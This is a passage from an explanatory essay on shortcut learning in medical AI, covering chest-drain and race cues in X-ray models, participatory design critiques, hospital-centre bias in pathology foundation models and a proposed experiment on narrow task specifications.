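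Deleting asthma from the records would treat it as an unintended cue, but it is medically relevant. The mismatch is between the deaths that occurred under unequal care and those that would have occurred under equal care. Hospitals can't record the second quantity, so researchers have to estimate it using medical knowledge. Tal argues that better data can increase this kind of bias, because they reflect the effects of unequal care more accurately.

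A narrow specification can help with both unintended cues and wrong targets, but only if it defines the target as carefully as the cues. "Predict which patients will need the most care next year" sounds specific but still lets a developer use cost as the label. In the chest-drain case, the drain was an unintended cue, and "collapsed lung" was arguably the wrong target for a model meant to find emergencies.

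### Rules that tie evidence to an intended use

Medical-device law already requires a kind of specification. In the United States, a manufacturer must state a device's intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence of safety and effectiveness for that use. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer has shown they are as safe and effective as an existing device with the same intended use. European law has a similar concept, the intended purpose, based on what the manufacturer states in sources such as the label, instructions and advertising.

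The EU's AI Act extends this approach to other systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and education. Its requirements are taking effect in stages. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The training and test data must be relevant to that purpose, sufficiently representative, and reflect the setting where people will use the system. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and consider foreseeable misuse.

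These rules should make it harder to sell a high-risk system based on a general score. But a stated intended use can satisfy a regulator and still permit a shortcut. "Detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays of adults" specifies the disease, the type of image and the patients, yet a model could meet that description largely by detecting chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model on the basis of its overall results.

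Reporting results separately for important subgroups would reduce this risk. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, such results are an important requirement for FDA approval. For collapsed lungs, this would require recording which patients had drains.

General-purpose models fit this approach less easily, because they have no single intended purpose. The AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that develop them. If another company adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, that company takes on a provider's duties and has to state the purpose itself. Saxon and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which the people who build a product define the model's job and the limits it must stay within.

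## Fourth view: experts and affected people know which cues should count

Whoever writes a narrow specification has to know which cues to rule out. In the chest-drain case, the specification needed the word "untreated", but nobody realized this until a radiologist read through the model's mistakes. People who hold the fourth view conclude that developers should involve stakeholders from the start. These include experts who know the setting, such as doctors and radiographers, and the people a system makes decisions about.

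### The argument from local knowledge

The argument starts from underspecification, which means that the data can't show which of several decision rules the makers intended. The data also can't settle which correlations are spurious, because "spurious" has several meanings and most of them involve a judgement, so someone has to supply this knowledge from outside the data.

Developers can supply only what they know, and they tend to know the same things. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues argue in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) that the product managers, analysts and engineers who define a machine-learning problem often lack experience of the lives their system will affect. Adding reviewers with the same background may not help much. Suppose each reviewer has an even chance of overlooking a cue. If three reviewers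 err independently, all three will overlook it one time in eight. If they have the same blind spots, all three will overlook it half the time, as often as one reviewer would alone.

People who work in a setting or are affected by it know things that the dataset doesn't record. A radiographer knows which patients get the portable machine. A clerk may know that a diagnosis code changed meaning when the billing rules changed, and a patient may know why people from their neighbourhood rarely appear in the hospital's records. Each can point to a way a model could get the right answer for the wrong reason, so involving them gives developers more possible shortcuts to test for.

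That conclusion is limited, because developers still have to test each suspicion. The argument also assumes that someone in the setting can notice the cue, which is not always true.

### Where the knowledge enters

The examples in this table are hypothetical, but they draw on the real cases of collapsed lungs, pneumonia, gallbladder surgery and surgical ink.

| Stage | What someone might know | What developers could then test |
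|---|---|---|
| Stating the problem | An emergency doctor knows that a patient with a chest drain already has a diagnosis | Whether the model finds collapsed lungs without drains |
| Labelling | A radiologist knows that two hospitals use different thresholds for "pneumonia" | Whether the scores hold up when the same doctors relabel X-rays from both |
| Choosing subgroups | A radiographer knows that the sickest patients get portable scans | Whether accuracy differs between portable and fixed machines |
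| Testing | A surgeon who teaches knows that trainees hold their instruments in unusual places | Whether the predicted safe zone moves with the instruments |
| Reporting failures | A nurse notices that false alarms follow moles marked with ink | Whether ink changes the model's score |

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 "participation brokers" for *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*. These brokers recruit participants and turn their contributions into something a development team can use. Several began by demonstrating a model, because few participants could discuss machine learning in the abstract. One explained to contributors why they had to photograph objects in different places and lighting. That instruction would also weaken any link between an object and its background, although the broker gave it only to get usable data.

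Labelling was harder. Participants knew a lot about the context of a label, but the models needed tidy categories, and some participants became frustrated when the conversation narrowed to data formats. Knowledge of how a label came about can easily get lost at this point.

The brokers disagreed about who should evaluate the finished model. Some wanted to bring back the people who had collected the data. Others, especially in medicine and law, preferred the intended users, such as general practitioners rather than the specialists who had labelled the cases. There is a good case for using intended users to find shortcuts, because a general practitioner is less likely to share the habits that shaped the specialists' labels.

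### Drawing what causes a label

Martin and colleagues propose using community-based system dynamics at the earliest stage, when a team decides what to predict. Researchers had already used this method in public health and ecology. People who live or work in a setting draw diagrams of what causes what, revise them together, and may turn them into a computer simulation. The method is also meant to teach participants to build such models themselves, rather than only supply information for someone else's model.

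The simplest drawing is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows marked plus or minus connect variables. All else equal, an increase in the variable at the start of an arrow increases the one at its end if the sign is plus and reduces it if the sign is minus.

Martin and colleagues use lending as their example. Payments raise a group's average credit score (plus) and defaults lower it (minus). A higher average score brings the group more loans (plus), and more loans mean more borrowers (plus). Because borrowers make payments and sometimes default, these links form loops. The loop through payments has no minus signs, so it reinforces itself, and a group with good scores gets more chances to improve them. The loop through defaults has one minus sign, so it counteracts growth.

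A stock-and-flow diagram adds quantities and delays. The number of borrowers is a stock. New loans are a flow that raises it, and repayments and defaults are flows that lower it. Once the participants have put numbers on the flows, a computer can simulate the system over several years, and they can check whether their assumptions produce the pattern they have seen in real life.

To show how such a drawing could reveal a confounder, take the algorithm that used the cost of care to stand for medical need. In effect, its designers had assumed a single arrow from need to spending. Someone who had struggled to get an appointment could have added another:

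$$\text{need} \xrightarrow{\;+\;} \text{spending} \xleftarrow{\;+\;} \text{access to care}$$

Access is a confounder here because it affects both the label (spending) and the inputs, such as the number of past visits in a patient's record. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of care, but the second can get only $6,000 of it. A model that predicts spending perfectly will rate the second patient as 40% less needy. The drawing can also show that a low rating keeps the patient out of the extra-care programme, so access stays poor and next year's spending stays low. Retraining the model on next year's data would repeat the mistake.

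A team that had drawn the second arrow would know to look for a measure of need that depends less on access. A count of diagnoses might be better than cost, but it would still depend partly on access, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

Martin and colleagues think that the equitable participation of Black Americans would probably have prevented this failure. That is plausible, but they reason from hindsight and did not run the exercise. In practice, researchers found the fault by comparing patients' scores with their health. Participants can also draw the wrong arrows in a diagram, and a simulation that reproduces the past doesn't prove that its causes are right. The fault here was a wrong target, which isn't clearly a shortcut, although the same kind of diagram could show why the hospital predicts pneumonia.

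### A cue that no doctor can see

Local knowledge helps less when nobody in the setting can perceive the cue. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists cannot do this, but the networks recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. (*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author.)

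The researchers tried to find the cue and failed. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases predicted it with an AUROC of at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the image, to hide differences in bone density, left the networks' AUROC at 0.94 or higher. A network that saw only one ninth of the picture, from the top row, did nearly as well as one that saw almost all of it. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

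Models trained to detect disease also encoded race. When the researchers froze such a model and trained only a new final layer to predict race, that layer identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. This doesn't show that the disease predictions used race. But if a model used race and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way of noticing.

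This limits the argument from local knowledge, though mainly for knowledge of images. A patient or a historian of medicine can suspect that race matters without having seen an X-ray, and can ask for error rates by race. Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking results for racial bias, because removing information about race from the images seems so difficult.

### Whether to remove age, sex and race

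Researchers disagree about whether developers should remove demographic information, even when they can. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Boston and five other collections. They measured fairness mainly by how often models missed disease in different groups. Across several diseases, models that encoded more about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups. Methods such as group DRO and adversarial training narrowed the gaps on the Boston X-rays without reducing overall AUROC much.

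The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gaps in Boston. This supports removing demographic information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) also supports it, since erasing sex, race and age from X-ray representations reduced the differences between age groups in how often models called ill patients healthy.

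However, among models that decide whether an X-ray is free of disease, the fairer ones had larger differences between groups in calibration, meaning how well a stated probability matches the true frequency. A stated risk of 20% would therefore mislead a doctor more about patients in one group than in another.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, make the case against strict removal. If a model's representation carries no information about a patient's group, the model must flag the same share of patients in every group, even if the disease is more common in one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of two groups that have the disease, and $q$ the share that the model flags in both. The model's error rate in each group is at least the difference between the share flagged and the share ill, so

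$$e_1 + e_2 \;\ge\; |p_1 - q| + |p_2 - q| \;\ge\; |p_1 - p_2|$$

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, and a model must flag both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clearly the disease shows in the images. Nobody would want equal rates for breast cancer in women and men, for example.

Balancing the training data can make a disease equally common in each group, but Petersen and colleagues argue that patients in one group may still arrive with more severe disease, perhaps because they see a doctor later. Forcing both groups into the same pattern of internal numbers could then make a model treat a severe case in one group like a mild case in the other. They conclude that removing demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and recommend checking accuracy in each group.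 They object mainly to removing the information completely, and accept that methods that only reduce it may help.

So a drop in accuracy after removal may mean that the model lost a shortcut or that it lost a medical signal. Glaucoma, for instance, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc at the back of the eye. To tell the two explanations apart, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, paired each patient who had a disease with a healthy one of the same sex and similar age, so that age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis. If a classifier had used age and sex only as stand-ins for the disease, erasing them should now lower accuracy no more than erasing arbitrary information does. If the signs of disease overlapped with the signs of age, erasing the age information should still lower accuracy more than that.

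Across 12 combinations of model and task, using eye photographs and chest X-rays, erasure lowered the AUROC every time, by up to 0.09. After matching, no drop exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect. Sharma concludes that all 12 drops are best explained by shortcuts. Matching on age alone would have been misleading, because in four combinations it left a small drop that disappeared only after matching on sex as well.

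The test can miss a real overlap. When Sharma shifted the data so that diseased eyes "looked older", erasure lowered the AUROC by 0.125 in the full data, but the test showed a drop of only 0.007. The classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from related features. One of the eye datasets yielded only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex. The study did not cover race, so it can't settle the dispute that *Reading Race* started.

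Developers should not always remove a cue that counts as a "shortcut" in Sharma's sense. Age is a real risk factor for glaucoma, as it is for hip fracture, so a screening programme might want a model to take it into account, though healthy older people would then get more false alarms. Race is a harder case because it may stand in for causes such as poverty, and that link varies between places and over time. Yang and colleagues say that whoever deploys a model should decide whether to allow such proxies. Many supporters of participation would reply that patients should have a say too.

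### Finding errors and having a say

The argument about local knowledge is that stakeholders find errors that developers miss. This is a factual claim, and a hospital could test it by giving the same model to two teams, one with radiographers and one without, and counting the shortcuts each team confirms. That reply is instead that decisions are more legitimate when the people who live with them have had a say, which could be true even if those people never found an error.

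Finding a model's faults and deciding how it should be used can happen separately. A company could pay ten radiographers to look for faults and fix everything they found, without letting anyone outside the company discuss whether hospitals should use the model. A panel of patients could decide that a model must not use race as a stand-in for poverty, even if that made it less accurate. The panel would have settled a question that nobody could settle by testing the model, though it would not have found an error.

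The claims also call for different people. A developer needs people who know how the data were produced to find errors, but needs the people a decision will affect to make it legitimate, whether or not they know anything about scanners. Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees mentioned both motives. Their organisations wanted to improve models' performance or legitimise their use, while many of the brokers personally wanted to give others more control over the technology.

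### What the critics say

Critics worry that organisations will use participation to collect useful information and to advertise their systems as legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation washing". They point out that machine learning already depends on huge numbers of participants, such as the online workers who labelled ImageNet and the web users who identify objects in pictures to prove they are human. Much of this work is unpaid, and people often don't know they are doing it.

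Attempts to correct biased data can have the same fault. Sloane and colleagues describe contractors for Google who photographed people from minority groups in the street, giving them small rewards for taking part and signing a consent form. Many shortcut researchers would recommend a more balanced dataset, but the people photographed had little power over the terms.

Critics also object to short consultations. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and the experts may then ignore what residents tell them. The first version of *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) cited Martin and colleagues' paper when it introduced this kind of participation. That seems a little harsh, since Martin and colleagues' method aims to teach communities to build their own models. But even a community that draws an excellent diagram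 may have no control over how a company uses it.

Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation conflicts with how technology companies grow. A company profits by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, while knowledge of a setting is local. This matters for shortcuts as well as for fairness. A radiographer in New York can explain who gets a portable scan there, but may not know which cues the model will meet in Indiana.

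In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications on participatory projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Project organisers usually decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each one played. The organisers' employers, or the law, often limited what participants could change. In some public-sector projects, legislation already required an AI risk-assessment tool, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to use it.

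Many projects used substitutes for the people affected. One asked teachers to imagine they were children. In another, a participant trained a model of their own preferences, which would vote on their behalf for an unspecified time, even if they changed their mind.

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviews, most of the brokers found model development the hardest stage to open to participants, because the work is technical and there are few dependable tools for involving others in it. They also struggled to recruit people who are affected by a system but don't use it. One said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms. Other researchers had recommended these projects as good examples, and the interviewers did not speak to the participants, so the usual experience may well be worse.

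### Replies to the critics

Sloane and colleagues still support participation, but they ask for consent, a way to opt out, fair pay, consultations designed for each setting, and long partnerships aimed at justice. These conditions would address the complaint about unpaid work but make participation more expensive, especially for a product used in hundreds of hospitals.

The difficulty with model development may matter less for shortcuts than it seems. One broker told Cooper and Zafiroglu that "once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there." A radiographer can explain that the metal markers on an X-ray are irrelevant without adjusting a network's weights. But some development choices are not purely technical. Group DRO, for example, gives up some average accuracy to do better on rare cases. In a hospital, that trade would affect patients, who can't discuss it unless a developer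 tells them about it.

Complete participation is also the wrong standard. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) called the idea absurd, because a stakeholder who joined in every decision would have no time for anything else. Delgado and colleagues instead suggest a framework for judging how much real influence a project gives its participants. It covers why the project needs participation, what is open to change, who takes part, in what form, and who holds the power.

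Lack of power damages the claim that consultation confers legitimacy much more than the claim that it exposes shortcuts. A radiographer's warning about portable scanners can be correct even if the company never paid for it, so a consultation without power may still expose a shortcut, provided that someone acts on the warning. But a consultation that could not have changed the decision gives people no real say in it.

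## Does narrowing a task expose shortcuts or breed them?

The third view recommends stating a task more narrowly, but narrow training data makes shortcuts easy to learn. A small dataset from one source may contain a single cue that works and few examples where it gives the wrong answer. Broader data contains more cues and more exceptions. In the invented cow example, 50 of the 1,000 photographs contradicted the grass rule. If all 1,000 had come from one dairy farm and one zoo, perhaps none would have, and a test set from the same two places would not reveal the problem.

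Broader data doesn't guarantee exceptions to a shortcut, though. Pooling data from two sources made the hospital a useful cue for pneumonia, and the image collection a useful cue for COVID-19. Adding a second source helps only if it weakens the link between the cue and the answer.

This case against narrowing concerns the training data and the test, whereas the third view is that only the specification should be narrowed, so evidence about one can't settle a claim about the other. The most detailed evidence on training data comes from pathology, because its competing models were trained on between two thousand and three million slides.

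### The hospital in the tissue slide

To diagnose cancer, pathologists cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and examine them under a microscope or as digital scans. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan, so each laboratory's slides have a slightly distinctive look. A pathology foundation model turns small tiles of these scans into lists of numbers, and developers train classifiers for particular tasks on those numbers.

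In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 tiles showing five types of cancer from five medical centres. All ten encoded the centre strongly. With Phikon-v2, the most extreme case, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

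They also checked whether the centre contributed to mistakes. They classified each tile by a vote among the most similar tiles, then looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. They used only breast and colon cancer, which had tiles from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. Among Phikon-v2's closest neighbours, over 95% did. This shows that the classifier used the centre information encoded in the numbers that represent each tile, but the result applies only to classifiers that compare tiles using all of those numbers. A classifier trained on the numbers could learn to ignore the centre.

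### How the robustness index works

De Jong and colleagues summarised each model in a robustness index. For every tile $i$, they found the 50 most similar tiles, then divided the number that shared its cancer type $y$ by the number that shared its centre $c$, adding up over all tiles:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \#\{j : y_j = y_i\}}{\sum_i \#\{j : c_j = c_i\}}$$

Above 1, cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2.

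Later studies use a different formula under the same name. It counts only the neighbours for which disease and centre disagree. Let $SO$ be the number with the same disease from another centre, and $OS$ the number with another disease from the same centre:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Suppose that among a tile's 50 neighbours, 28 share both its disease and its centre, 7 share only the disease, 12 share only the centre and 3 share neither. The first formula gives 35/40, or 0.88, and the second gives 7/19, or 0.37. Both scores are below the point where as many neighbours share the disease as share the centre, which is 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. But the second score makes the problem look much worse, so scores from the two formulas aren't comparable.

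Kömen, de Jong and colleagues used the second version in a larger study, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. It covered 20 models and about 100,000 tiles from 34 centres, in 28 biological classes, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work. A simple classifier could identify which hospital a tile came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the numbers the models produced. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

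*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Even at the best score, roughly one in eight of the informative neighbours matched the hospital instead of the disease. Robustness rose with the amount of training data (correlation 0.692).

### A margin for every tile

A single average can hide the tiles on which a model is most vulnerable. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens also found, in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026), that the index leaves out many tiles because none of their closest neighbours are of the informative kind. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from two hospitals, only 10% to 46% of tiles counted towards a model's score.

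Their alternative searches outwards from each tile until it has found five neighbours of each informative kind. If $d_{SO}$ is the average distance to those with the same disease from another centre, and $d_{OS}$ the average distance to those with another disease from the same centre, the tile's margin is

$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive margin means the tiles with the same disease are closer. All 20 models had some tiles with a negative margin. On Camelyon, the share of tiles with a margin at or below zero ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

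These scores describe how a model arranges its representations, but a classifier built on them may not use the centre to make its predictions. Grisi and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on data in which they had linked the centre to the diagnosis, and strengthened the link step by step. Models with higher typical margins lost less accuracy on balanced tests, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The margin therefore predicts how readily a classifier will take the shortcut when its training data contain one.

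In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) planted the same kind of link at five strengths in four tasks that required diagnosing a whole slide. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between laboratories, lowered the study's combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 cases, perhaps because it removed useful information along with those differences.

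### More slides, mixed results

Models trained on more data tend to be more robust, which supports the case for breadth, but they also tend to be newer and larger. Comparing successive versions of the same model is somewhat fairer. The table combines de Jong and colleagues' ratios with the slide counts and median Camelyon margins from Grisi and colleagues.

| Model and successor | Training slides | Ratio of disease to centre | Median margin |
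|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon, Phikon-v2 | 6,000, then 58,000 | 0.84, then 0.74 | −0.20, then −0.21 |
| UNI, UNI2-h | 100,000, then over 350,000 | 0.88, then 0.93 | −0.03, then 0.04 |
| Virchow, Virchow2 | 1.5 million, then 3.1 million | 0.93, then 1.2 | 0.16, then 0.20 |

Two of the successors improved a little and one got worse, despite nearly ten times as many slides. Across all 20 models, slide count and median margin on Camelyon have a rank correlation of only about 0.2. Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, came last, while CONCH, trained on about 21,000, tied for first with Virchow2.

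CONCH learned from images paired with text, which may explain part of its success. A caption usually describes the tissue, not the scanner, so encoding the scanner does less to help a model match images to captions. Training with text seems to help other models too, but not reliably. BIFOLD lists models trained this way among the best performers in the study by Kömen and colleagues. In Carretero and colleagues' experiment, the two models trained with text had the highest average scores, but one of them, KEEP, did poorly on Camelyon.

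### Variety in the right place

Developers can improve robustness with far fewer images if those images vary in the right way. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that uses 91 scans of almost the same tissue, one for each combination of 13 staining recipes and seven scanners. Software aligned the scans so that each tile has a counterpart in every other scan.

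At each training step, the researchers take tiles from the same 900 locations in two of the scans. The model has to match each tile from one scan to its counterpart among the 900 from the other. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the model can't use those cues to choose and has to use the tissue. The researchers adjust less than 5% of each model's weights, and the versions they keep have trained for at most 200 steps.

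All seven models became more robust. Phikon-v2's robustness index rose from 0.47 to 0.84. Midnight-12k, which was trained on only 12,000 slides, rose from 0.76 to 0.91. Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million, had scored 0.86 before the same treatment. The researchers used the robustness benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep, so these scores are somewhat inflated. But every model's average performance also rose in predicting gene activity and in classifying whole slides, and the researchers used neither test to choose the versions. Several models' confidence estimates became less accurate.

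Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report similar gains for ten models, whose average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, though Phikon reached only 0.63. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations of Camelyon tiles formed groups that partly matched the medical centres and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards the pattern was reversed, although fine-tuning had used no slides from those centres. The paper doesn't explain the procedure, so other researchers can't yet check or repeat it.

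Studies of smaller interventions support the same conclusion. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, which examined soft-tissue tumours, found that models performed better on new stains and scanners when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes a later change, made when developers train a classifier for a particular task. In an experiment with 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients, adding a penalty for sensitivity to technical differences made the classifiers more robust and more accurate.

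These results support the critics of narrow data, but for a more specific reason than dataset size. The 91 scans cover a narrow range of tissue, and they show the same tissue with a wide range of stains and scanners, which are the unintended cues. They therefore contain exceptions to the shortcut that a million ordinary slides may lack. As with most training remedies, though, someone first had to know which cues to vary.

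### Specialists inside and outside their field

Results from prostate cancer grading suggest that narrow training data does not always breed shortcuts. Ebbert and Della Corte tested how well models graded tiles by how abnormal the glands looked. HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, graded 59.7% of tiles from unfamiliar slides correctly, while the six general pathology models scored between 47.2% and 51.9%.

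HistoEncoder also encoded the slide most strongly. A classifier could tell which of the nine slides a tile came from 90.3% of the time, compared with 81% to 85% for the other models. Specialised training seems to have made both the disease and the slide easier to detect, so how strongly a model encodes a cue is a poor guide to how well it will do on new slides. The test included only nine patients from one hospital, and the ranking could easily change with more.

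Prost40M, another model trained only on prostate tissue, had the second-lowest median margin of the 20 models on the lymph-node tiles that Grisi and colleagues used. A model trained on everyday photographs had a higher margin than 11 of the pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours. Prost40M's poor result on lymph nodes may not matter to a hospital that only needs prostate grades, but it matters a great deal if someone reuses the model for another organ, as developers do with foundation models.

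These problems don't show up in a narrow test, whatever the training data. When Ebbert and Della Corte trained and tested seven models on tiles from the same slide, all seven scored 71% to 80%, about 20 to 27 points higher than on unfamiliar slides. They cite earlier work that found that putting tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets could inflate performance estimates by up to 41%.

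### General models that compare slides

General-purpose language models that accept images are a more extreme test of breadth, since pathology is a tiny part of what they learn. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared six of them with five pathology models. Each question shows a reference tile and two candidates. One candidate has the same type of tissue as the reference but comes from a different slide or institution, and a model that relies on tissue picks this one. The other has a different type of tissue but comes from the same slide or institution, and a model that relies on stain or scanner picks it instead. Guessing scores 50%.

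Zhang and colleagues also tested the image encoders from three of the language models separately. An encoder turns a picture into numbers. For the encoders and pathology models, they checked which candidate's numbers were closer to the reference's.

| Dataset | What differs | Pathology models | Encoders alone | Whole language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (HER2ST) | Slide | 44–46% | 41–48% | 53–57% |
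| Bowel (CCTGS) | Slide | 55–72% | 57–65% | 64–75% |
| Breast (TIGER) | Slide | 19–23% | 34–36% | 35–46% |
| Lymph nodes (CAMELYON16) | Institution | 40–64% | 56–60% | 56–73% |
| Lung (TCGA) | Institution | 18–44% | 39–41% | 47–59% |
| Breast (BEETLE) | Institution | 45–57% | 33–55% | 50–58% |

The pathology models scored about 20% on TIGER, well below guessing, so they were following the wrong signal. The language models usually did better, but less consistently than the paper's title suggests. They also scored below 50% on TIGER, and on BEETLE the best model of each kind scored almost the same. When all three tiles came from the same slide, the pathology models were more accurate.

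The breadth of image training can't explain the whole advantage. Zhang and colleagues tested the encoders of three language models separately, and the full models beat their encoders in 16 of 18 comparisons. The full models must have benefited from their other components or from the question in words, which the encoders didn't receive.

Zhang and colleagues also report that pathology models with more training data did no better on these questions. They compared only five pathology models, so this is weak evidence against the correlation Kömen and colleagues found among 20.

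Earlier results on text are mixed as well. RoBERTa, which had stronger pretraining than BERT, relied on fewer of the surface patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found, but model size made little difference in McMilin's experiments with unanswerable sentences. Larger models may have more exceptions to surface patterns to learn from when a question has an answer, but only irrelevant cues to use when the question is unanswerable.

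### General chatbots against specialised clinical tools

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Vishwanath and colleagues tested three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two specialised products that answer doctors' questions. The table combines scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with ratings from the study's published *Peer Review File*.

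| System | 500 exam questions | 500 HealthBench items, out of 100 | 100 real queries, rated 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better on all three tests, though Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions on the exam. The reviewers objected that HealthBench comes from OpenAI, which also makes one of the general models, and one reviewer added that an OpenAI model had done all the scoring in the first draft. The reviewers also worried that the general models might have been trained on the exam and HealthBench questions, which are public.

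Vishwanath and colleagues responded by using a panel of three models as judges and adding the 100 real queries, which doctors at a New York hospital had typed into a chatbot during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and all ranked the general models higher. Memorised test questions can't explain that result, but the queries came from doctors already using a GPT model, so they may suit general chatbots.

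None of this measures reliance on shortcuts, because the researchers didn't remove or alter a cue to see whether the answers changed. A tool that scored lower might rely on fewer shortcuts.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of narrowness either. One reviewer pointed out that the two clinical tools are also broad, because they take questions from every branch of medicine. Their makers don't disclose which language models they are built on, so the gap could come from an older base model or from how the tools look up sources. The same reviewer cited another benchmark, NOHARM, on which a specialised model slightly outperformed the best general one.

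### An experiment on the specification

The studies of pathology models and clinical tools compare systems that differ in data, size and design. To test the third view, researchers would have to hold those fixed and change only how the task is stated. Zhang and colleagues came close by giving each of two language models the same tiles with two different prompts. One prompt asked only which candidate was more similar. The other told the model to attend to the cells and tissue structure and to ignore staining and imaging artefacts.

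The narrower prompt raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by one to four percentage points. For Gemini 3 Flash on the lymph-node tiles, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.5%. The gains are small, and the whole benchmark has only 2,200 comparisons between institutions, so their size is uncertain. The prompt also named the unintended cues, so someone had to know about them already. The third view is a stronger claim, that a precise statement of the task helps people find shortcuts they did not know about.

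Researchers could test that claim directly by planting shortcuts in a model. Suppose they train a chest X-ray model on data where eight cues, such as a marker in one corner or a slight change in brightness, are linked to the diagnosis. They edit images to confirm that the model uses all eight, then give teams of testers the same model, data and time. They tell half the teams only that the model should find collapsed lungs. They give the other half a narrow specification that states the purpose, the patients, the setting and the kinds of evidence that may count.

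The people who write the narrow specification must not know which cues the researchers will plant, or they could list them. The other teams should receive a text of the same length, so that extra reading doesn't explain the result. A team scores a point for each planted shortcut it confirms by changing the cue and checking whether the model's answer changes, and loses a point for each cue it wrongly identifies as a shortcut. To test for these errors, the data should also contain a few cues that predict the diagnosis but that the model ignores.

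The number of teams depends on the size of the effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between the two groups, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

teams. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points and the narrow specification adds 1.5 points, $d$ is 1 and each group needs about 16 teams. If it adds half as much, each needs about 63.

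A higher total for the teams with the narrow specification would support the third view. But the researchers should also count the planted cues that the specification happens to rule out separately from those it leaves open. These teams might find more of the cues it rules out and fewer of the others, because a precise list of what to check can draw attention away from everything else.

This design can show whether a narrow specification exposes shortcuts, but not whether it creates them, because the model is already trained. To test that, the teams would have to train their own models from a large pool of X-rays from many hospitals. A team told to serve one emergency department might train only on that department's patients, and so discard the exceptions that would have weakened a shortcut. Counting the shortcuts in the finished models would show how often a narrow specification leads developers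 to choose narrow data.

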